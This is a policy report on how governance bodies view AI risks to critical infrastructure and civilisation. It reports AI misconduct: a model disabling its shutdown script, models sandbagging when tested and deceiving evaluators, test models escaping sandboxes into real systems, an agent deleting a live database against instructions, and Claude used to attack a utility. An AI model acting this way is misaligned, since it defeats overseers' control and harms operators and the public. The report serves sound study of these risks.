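# AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure and to Civilisation: Why Governance Bodies Are More Concerned

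## The two concerns and the bodies that raise them

Since 2023, governments, regulators, security agencies and United Nations bodies have warned increasingly often about two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). One is disruption of the systems that supply power, water, money and communications. The other is lasting harm to human civilisation, including, in the worst case, human extinction. There is more evidence for the first danger than the second. Hackers attacked American water systems in the summer of 2026, but no one has observed AI causing a civilisation to collapse. This report examines why official bodies are giving these warnings now and how well founded the warnings are.

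### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as power, water, finance, transport, health care and communications. The United States counts 16 such sectors, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a Microsoft-funded workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre.

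Water utilities, for example, use pumps to push water through mains, valves to set the pressure, and chemicals to kill germs. In the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026), John Boisvert, who runs the utility Pennichuck Water, explains that technicians can now turn a valve or change a chemical dose remotely. They do this through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as valves, switches and turbines. Programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that each run a particular pump or valve, do much of this work. Information technology (IT), by contrast, is what staff use for office tasks such as email, bills and records.

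Remote control saves money. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, runs with less than half the staff it would need offline, its superintendent told the New Hampshire Bulletin. But remote control can also let an intruder operate the equipment. Joshua Corman, a security specialist who has worked with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described how an attacker could change the pressure fast enough to burst pipes, run pumps until they burn out, or silence alarms. While crews replace a main or a pump, a nearby hospital could have no water to sterilise instruments, fight fires or control the temperature of its wards. It may turn away emergency patients and postpone surgery. A failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it is called a cascade.

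Some limits on the danger are mechanical. Corman recommends valves that moderate pressure changes regardless of the computer's commands, and he says such devices can cost less than cybersecurity.

### Three ways AI bears on infrastructure

Crichton and colleagues divide AI risk to infrastructure into malicious use by outsiders and failure of the AI that operators install themselves. Dependence on shared suppliers should be a separate category, because it can harm an operator that has made no mistake and that no one is targeting.

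**AI as an attacker's tool.** An intruder can use AI to find a way in, write malicious code or understand unfamiliar equipment. The security specialists interviewed in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say AI has cut the time and expertise that break-ins take, though they do not think it has fundamentally changed how break-ins work. An attacker once had to obtain an industrial controller, or study its manuals, before attacking one successfully.

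An intrusion in Mexico shows both halves of that judgement. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area in January 2026. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology and no real knowledge of it. Anthropic's Claude model, which the attacker was using to explore the network, identified a server that linked the offices to industrial equipment, then ran an automated password-guessing attack against it. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The company also played down fears of AI disrupting infrastructure on its own, a capability it had not seen among real attackers. This assessment carries some weight because Dragos sells security for industrial systems and could profit from overstating the threat.

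American agencies have since sounded more urgent. On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and others warned that attackers using AI-generated scripts posed an "active threat" to a widely used family of Siemens controllers, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* and Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026).

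One concern is that AI an operator installs in its own plant can fail, even without an attacker. Often this AI is something other than a chatbot, such as a statistical model that predicts from sensor readings when a generator is likely to break down. Nine security and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries list the hazards in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). A model can drift, losing accuracy as the plant changes and the incoming data stop resembling the data it learned from. False alarms can distract operators, and staff who rely on the model may forget how to run the equipment by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also produce plausible falsehoods, and the agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

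An attacker may also target an AI component by tampering with its data or feeding it misleading instructions, so attacks and failures are not entirely separate.

It is hard to establish how much of this AI is already in place. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in operational technology, though older predictive systems had been used in infrastructure for years. By December 2025 CISA and its partners were describing industrial devices with built-in AI, some of which may need an internet connection to function.

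One concern is that many operators depend on the same few AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, found in 2025 that a small number of firms supply the specialised chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI, and that customers have few alternatives. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites this finding and concludes that if banks use these suppliers for core work, one outage could affect many banks at once.

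Engineers use the term common-mode failure when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. For example, two hospitals with no connection to each other could stop working in the same minute because both rent the same software. This differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, as when a hospital stops working because its water supply has failed. An operator can't see the risk of a common-mode failure by inspecting only its own plant, which is a fair argument for having someone look at the whole sector.

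### Frontier AI, agents and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and the World Internet Conference deliberately sets no threshold of size or computing power. The model that predicts generator faults is not frontier AI. Concern about infrastructure therefore includes a good deal of older, simpler software, while concern about civilisation is mostly about frontier AI.

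An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using software tools, with little human intervention. Its mistakes can take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's take effect only if a person acts on them. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then hurried to separate the databases that developers experiment on from those that businesses rely on.

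That was a costly accident, but it falls well short of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Both conditions must hold, so a program that misbehaves until someone switches it off does not qualify. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic affected real systems outside the test. These cases are more relevant, though a model leaving its test environment is still some way from one that nobody can bring back under control.

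### Catastrophic, existential and civilisational harm

Catastrophic harm is harm on a very large scale, but researchers set the threshold in different places. A probability of "catastrophe" is therefore of little use unless readers know how many deaths or how much damage the term covers. A plausible example is an engineered disease that kills tens of millions of people, after which societies recover.

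Existential harm is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which AI systems permanently held power and people had no say in their own future would count, even if billions of people were still alive.

Harm to civilisation is lasting damage to the institutions and systems on which large societies depend. It includes existential harm but is broader. If banking, the courts and tax collection broke down across a continent for a generation, most people might survive and their descendants might eventually recover, but the harm would be much more serious than an economic downturn. The imagined epidemic would also count as harm to civilisation if the institutions did not recover.

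Official documents do not always separate the two concerns. The World Internet Conference, for instance, puts catastrophic and existential risks into a single category, covering consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and possibly threatening to humanity's long-term survival. A single category is convenient for a policy document but makes the evidence harder to weigh, since good reasons to expect a disaster are not necessarily reasons to expect extinction.

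### Who gives the warnings

A governance body is an organisation that makes, enforces or advises on public rules. Their powers differ greatly, as some bodies can follow a warning with a fine while others can only advise.

Legislatures can create duties, as the European Union did in its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches different obligations to them. Supervisors apply the law to particular companies, but only within the authority the law gives them, which can turn out to be limited. Sabin recounts that under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

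Security agencies mostly issue guidance and alerts, and they can move quickly. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and six other US bodies, came out on 7 April and had an update by 22 July. But these agencies usually cannot compel anyone to act. The guidance on AI in operational technology states that it imposes no requirements and that any action under it is voluntary. It also acknowledges help from BP and five companies that sell network or security products. Drawing on these companies' expertise is sensible, though they have an interest in the subject. Standards bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, also publish voluntary frameworks.

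Scientific bodies assess evidence by testing models directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or by reviewing others' research, as the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* does. Their influence depends on whether people with power believe them. Intergovernmental organisations, such as the United Nations, give states a place to negotiate common positions, but the results bind only the states that agree to them.

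One organisation may do several of these jobs. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, regulates water and co-wrote the FBI advisory. Other influential voices are not governance bodies. Dragos is a company, and the World Internet Conference, which gathered contributors from Chinese technology firms, universities and international organisations, says it does not speak for any country. Their evidence may be good, but it does not represent an official position.

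### Where the two concerns meet and part

The two concerns overlap because large societies depend on infrastructure, and a long enough failure of power, water and payments across a wide enough area would itself harm civilisation. But most infrastructure failures come nowhere near that, and civilisation could also be harmed in other ways, such as by an engineered disease or loss of control of AI. Attacks on water systems are happening now, while many of the gravest scenarios depend on AI more capable than today's. Operators can repair a burst water main and learn from the failure, but nobody could reverse an extinction or use its lessons to prevent another. Waiting for proof is therefore much harder to defend for existential harm than for mistakes that can be corrected, where it is a reasonable policy. The World Internet Conference accepts that the triggers and likelihood of such extreme events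 remain uncertain, yet it still wants safeguards in place before developers deploy systems that could cause them.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Officials draw on four kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another.

Scenarios describe how a harm could come about and what would follow. In spring 2026 Corman ran one at Dartmouth College in which doctors, emergency workers and security experts had to cope with a loss of water to two New Hampshire towns, with a 20-sided die used to introduce random setbacks. One of the organisers, an emergency physician, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that he was surprised by how quickly people had to make grave decisions with little information. The exercise produced a useful finding about hospitals, but it did not estimate how likely such a loss of water is.

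Controlled tests show what an AI system can do under set conditions. Researchers often test attack skills on a cyber range, a simulated network that keeps attacks away from real systems. Frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on ranges with no active defenders. Whether this result carries over to a real system depends on the target, and a small rural utility may also have little active defence. Tests of obedience are harder to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

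Incident records show what has happened, though often only in part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from news reports. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Some of that rise could come from journalists' growing interest in AI. Individual entries also need care. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the entry on Monterrey, is an AI-written summary with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

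Even a well-documented incident can leave the main questions open. According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, CISA saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that month, and some places had to issue boil-water notices or run equipment by hand. We can't tell from that count how many of the attackers used AI. Their identity is also unsettled. The New Hampshire Bulletin reports that the US has tentatively attributed the attacks to Iran, while Khaleej Times reported in August that federal officials had not formally linked them to Iran.

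Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect. Of the four, only they directly estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Readers can check a forecaster's record on elections or the progress of AI models, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so an estimate of its probability is best read as a measure of how worried thoughtful people are.

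## What official bodies have said about harm to civilisation

Official texts on this subject carry different kinds of authority. A scientific assessment is as reliable as its evidence, while a diplomatic statement contains wording that governments could agree on, so it is a better guide to politics than to risk. Most of what official bodies have published on catastrophe since 2023 is one of these two kinds, and very little of it obliges anyone to act.

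### The summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, who included the United States and China, wrote that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". They gave no probability and cited no studies. They claimed only that such harm was possible, which is probably why so many governments could sign.

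In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote more specifically that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China did not sign the statement.

The focus shifted at the Paris summit of February 2025, where about 60 countries and organisations backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mostly with access, work and energy. The United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough. The hosts also changed the event's name, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

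The AI summits are a poor gauge of what governments privately believe about catastrophe. Their names and communiqués suggest that concern peaked in 2024, but each host picks the theme, and France and India both had AI industries to promote.

### The Security Council

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", which was the developers' view rather than a UN finding. At another council meeting on AI in December 2024, he argued that every delay in setting international guardrails raised the risk for everyone.

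The opening speakers in the September 2025 debate understood the danger very differently. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript of that meeting, not an official record. When Guterres said that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm", he was talking about who authorises lethal force. He wanted a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and he wanted people to make any decision on nuclear weapons. He also told the council that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in minutes.

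Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, was the one who raised the survival of humanity. He told the council that if AI's abilities pass human levels without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", putting all of humanity at risk. He asked governments to plan for such possibilities "even if their probability is small", without calling them likely. He also said that, if trends held, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years.

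Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued for smaller models that more countries could build, and for better performance in languages other than English. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its keepers or become a companion. He then warned of inequality, a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and countries without it.

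The gravest warning came from an invited scientist, and a briefing to the council commits no member to anything. The same applies to the address that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the council in September 2026, which Associated Press covered in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*. Their warning has some credibility because their companies would have to follow any rules the council's members made, but they also gain when the world regards their products as immensely powerful.

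### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Scientists made the case in more detail in two assessments published in 2026. Bengio chairs the first, the *International AI Safety Report*. He told the Security Council that its mandate comes from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, that more than 100 independent experts contribute to it, and that it records where experts agree and where they disagree.

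In the 2026 edition, published in February, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously. They also reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was. Their assessment came before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had affected real systems outside the test.

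The second assessment came in July from a panel that the UN General Assembly had created the year before. Its 40 members come from countries as politically distant as the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in a personal capacity, and according to its disclaimer, it does not represent the UN's views. The members broadly agree on the text, though none has to endorse every point.

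The panel warns above all that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two ways this could happen. Private individuals with little expertise could use AI to do serious harm through cyberattacks, biotechnology or financial manipulation. People could also lose control of AI agents, a risk the panel expects to grow significantly as developers give agents more freedom to act. The panel does not estimate the probability of either, and does not discuss human extinction.

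The evidence behind these statements is uneven. The panel has reasonable support for its claim that models sometimes break instructions, since researchers have seen them do it in laboratories, including to avoid being shut down. However, its source for the shutdown behaviour is a 2024 survey of AI deception, which is old for this field. The panel is also right that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, but engineers use many things without such a guarantee, and we can't infer from its absence how often failures will occur or how bad they will be. The argument that control will get harder as AI helps to build better AI depends partly on what "some forecasters" expect.

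Governments had singled out biology at Bletchley, but the panel lists misuse of chemical and biological technology among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents, but that the real extent of the risk, and the conditions under which someone could cause a pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

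It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel takes this argument from the *International AI Safety Report*, which it cites repeatedly. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. The two assessments are therefore not independent, but the panel's wider membership shows that the argument has support well beyond the Western institutions where it began.

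Public statements about the panel's findings used increasingly strong wording. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which is close to the report's wording. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. UN News' *‘The science is here’* then said that the risks to the human species were "already" too high. Anyone who read only the news item would wrongly think that 40 scientists had found humanity in present danger.

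### China's three frameworks

China has the clearest written record of an official body changing its views, because one committee has rewritten the same document every September. The committee, TC260, sets national cybersecurity standards. It wrote the latest version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

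TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was the first Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarises the scenario: the committee could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

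In version 2.0, the committee added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence as a trigger, and a governance principle about trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework as otherwise keeping its old structure and classifying risks more finely. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance and linked it to the long-term survival of humanity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified growing concern about loss of control, alongside concern about the abuse of open-source models.

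Both of those versions described what AI might one day do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes what models have reportedly done already. According to the industry accounts it draws on, one model altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user ordered it to shut down. Some models deliberately did worse on a task once they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of their isolated environment in pursuit of better scores and intruded on real outside systems.

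The committee lists deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions among the inherent faults of models, alongside making up facts. It evidently regards both behaviours as defects for engineers to deal with now. In the preface, the committee looks further ahead, noting signs that AI is beginning to improve itself and calling for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human control. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks and names human survival among the things to protect.

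The framework is also a political document. The committee calls innovation the first priority. Under supply-chain risks, it accuses "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of using export controls to cut others off from chips and software.

Chinese President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. On 15 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state oversight to contain it, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Their position differs somewhat from the fear of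 extinction common in the American debate.

### How the World Internet Conference rates the evidence

The World Internet Conference report, dated November 2026, is useful because it rates evidence and severity separately for each risk. The ratings below are slightly shortened.

| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already, with incidents rising rapidly |
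| Information integrity | False content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial harm already, with a widening reach |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; rising risk of failure, misjudgement and overreliance | Increasing harm, with potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Slow effects on jobs, education and thinking, still emerging | Limited harm so far, building up over time |
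| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mainly capability tests and expert judgement | Actual harm emerging; potential consequences severe |

The rating for catastrophic risk seems inconsistent, because it combines little real-world exposure with emerging actual harm. The harm is presumably the cited OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which were serious intrusions but had consequences on the scale of a cyberattack. The ratings are also qualitative comparisons, so a reader can't tell how much harm would move a risk from one grade to another.

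Expert judgement, one of the two main supports for this rating, also needs to be treated with some caution. The cited sources include statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to forbid certain dangerous uses and capabilities. People sign such appeals because they are already worried. The appeals are therefore good evidence that respected researchers take the danger seriously, but they give little indication of how many others disagree.

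The writers are firmer about what developers should do. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to take over a system or shut it down. They also want developers to be cautious with work that could lead to artificial superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance across important fields) until developers have established that it is safe and controllable.

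Few governments could check whether developers had done so. The assessment covered 24 countries, using information up to the end of August 2026, and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Neither this assessment nor the United Nations panel's covers military AI, although war is one of the more obvious ways to damage a civilisation. The General Assembly restricted the panel to civilian matters, and the World Internet Conference set the same limit for itself. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere. Guterres told the Security Council in 2025 that the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on it the previous December, and that he had since sent the Assembly a report.

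### Washington and Beijing in September 2026

President Trump's position in September 2026 was hard to read as a single policy. By the middle of the month he had rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong, smart president (Axios, September 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). About two weeks later he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

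The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could still matter if companies give it enough access and publish its findings. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026). The appointment makes someone in government responsible for the subject, but it does not create any duty for developers.

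Trump also met Xi that month, after rejecting guardrails and before signing the accord. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, September 2026). The incident channel is the more practical of the two, since without it each government might mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

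### Where concern has grown

Concern has grown most clearly about control of AI agents. In 2024 TC260 said only that a loss of control was not impossible. By 2026 it listed specific misbehaviour, and the UN panel, whose members work separately from TC260, called agents a "step change" for governance. The two bodies rely partly on the same few reported cases, but the change is still substantive because both now cite things that models have done.

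Official positions on engineered disease show much less sign of change. Governments named biotechnology as a risk at Bletchley, and nearly three years later the UN panel still could not establish the size of the danger. None of these bodies has put a probability on human extinction. The Bletchley text already used the word "catastrophic", so its reappearance in 2026 is not evidence of new alarm. American initiatives now have "superintelligence" in their names, but this is only a change of vocabulary until someone attaches an obligation to the term.

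Some obligations exist, mostly for narrower problems. EU legislators copied the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" almost word for word into the preamble of the AI Act, and the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Standard reports that in May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. These measures deal with programs that exceed their permissions, which engineers can test for and regulators can investigate. They may do more to prevent a catastrophe than another declaration warning about the danger.

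## What official bodies have said and required about AI in critical infrastructure

Official advice about AI in infrastructure is more practical than warnings about risks to civilisation, because the pumps and substations already exist and somebody is responsible for each of them. Little of it is compulsory. The European Union has passed binding rules but postponed those for infrastructure until December 2027. The United States and its closest allies have mostly published voluntary guidance.

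### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The Annex III entry on infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not cover banks or hospitals, but other parts of Annex III cover some of what they do, such as credit scoring and emergency triage.

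*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its provider, the company that supplies it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law excludes software that serves only convenience, efficiency or better performance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators explained that the old definition risked covering more AI than the danger justified.

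The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published draft guidelines in May 2026 to help companies apply the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the infrastructure chapter, describes a narrow category. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The operator must also be a "critical entity", meaning one that has this official designation under a separate EU directive. These are some of the Commission's examples, slightly shortened:

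| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Offers insights on traffic flow but changes nothing itself |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in load distribution or grid stability | Monitors the grid's computer networks for cyberattacks |
| Digital | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts network load |
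| Water and gas | Senses pressure in a water system | Predicts gas pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |

The gas example makes sense as long as the safety systems really are separate. A wrong prediction would then lead to a needless repair or an unexpected breakdown, but the emergency valve would still close.

The exclusion of cybersecurity tools is harder to defend. If an AI tool mistook normal traffic on a power company's network for an attack and cut off a substation's controls, people could lose power just as they could if a safety component failed. The Act's preamble does support the Commission, since it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and other EU laws deal with the security of networks and digital products. But those laws were written mainly with intruders in mind, rather than mistakes made by the security tools themselves.

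The designation condition also means that a pressure controller can be high-risk at one utility and outside the category at an undesignated utility next door, even though a failure could burst pipes in the same way at both. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators don't have to tell AI suppliers they have been designated, and can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. A supplier may therefore not learn which rules apply until a customer requires compliance.

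### The duties and the delay

Under the AI Act, a provider of high-risk AI must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records, and build in logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. For a controller that sets water pressure, this would probably mean testing what happens when a sensor fails and giving staff a way to override the software. Providers of infrastructure AI generally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Operators must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs for at least six months.

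If the AI seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must tell the authorities within two days of learning about it. Breaking the main duties for high-risk AI can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

National authorities will do most of the supervising. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but Article 75 excludes infrastructure safety components, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National regulators know their own grids and water networks but may know much less about testing AI, the area where the World Internet Conference found most countries weakest.

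The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said that the technical standards to help providers comply and the national authorities to enforce the rules were behind schedule, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs. They did not argue that the danger had shrunk, so the delay is weak evidence about official concern in either direction, but it leaves operators without these protections for longer.

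Incident reporting is probably delayed as well. Legislators postponed the section that defines a high-risk system but not the article that requires reporting, so for now the duty seems not to apply to any system.

The exemption for products already on sale may matter more than the 16 months. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that launches a pressure controller in November 2027 could still be selling it under the exemption in 2035, and industrial equipment often stays in service for decades. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning a product, since a significant change would make all the duties apply at once.

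Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities have less time and must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. This deadline could apply to equipment at some publicly owned water utilities, depending on whether regulators treat those utilities as public authorities.

### Guidance from the United States and its allies

The US Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The department was worried about attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and badly designed or installed AI. It suggested separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. For example, it suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that operators be open about how they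 use AI.

Dividing the work this way makes sense. A water utility can't inspect the model inside a product it buys, so someone further up the supply chain has to. But the framework is voluntary, and it soon lost its political backing. The department wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Two months after publication, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the board.

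The December 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners is also voluntary but narrower, addressing only infrastructure owners and operators. Besides model drift, CISA names "safety-process bypasses" as a significant risk. For instance, a plant might have a rule that a pump can't start while a valve is shut, and software tuned to raise output might bypass it. The German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies co-wrote the guidance, so some European operators already have official advice about hazards that the AI Act will not regulate until the end of 2027.

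On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance specifically on AI agents. It is addressed to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* (2026) says the guidance focuses on high-impact systems that support governments and critical infrastructure. Forrester, a research firm, expects the guidance to spread well beyond those users. It may be right, but it is promoting its own security framework as the way to follow the guidance.

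The danger is that an agent with access to something important may do something its owner did not expect. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* (2026) quotes the agencies telling organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". The agencies also want organisations to be able to contain and reverse an agent's mistakes, even if this makes the agent less efficient. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the practical advice as using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. An operator can ignore this advice without breaking any law.

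*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, announced that NIST would adapt its voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The planned profile would help operators decide what to require of an AI system and explain those requirements to developers and suppliers.

The note names few dangers outright, but its requirements show what worries NIST. NIST wants AI in infrastructure to behave predictably, resist attempts to fool it, and degrade gracefully, losing functions gradually and warning its supervisors when conditions get bad. One example is a plant-monitoring system that tracks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the system. Another is a robot with a simple, predictable controller that can take over and bring the robot to a safe stop.

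Sheh and Stanley expect infrastructure to rely more and more on AI, and they cite no attack or accident. This official attention comes from growing use, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever misused AI. They also ask operators to tell NIST how they currently use AI, which suggests that the institute's knowledge of this is still incomplete.

These documents can lead to quite different conclusions about the same system. NIST's first example of AI for infrastructure is an agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own, within tested and verified guardrails. Under the Five Eyes advice, an operator would struggle to justify giving that agent control of anything critical. In Europe, the agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category because its purpose is cybersecurity. NIST could reconcile its position with the Five Eyes advice by setting a demanding standard for "tested and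 verified", but it has not written that standard yet.

### Should AI be a critical sector itself?

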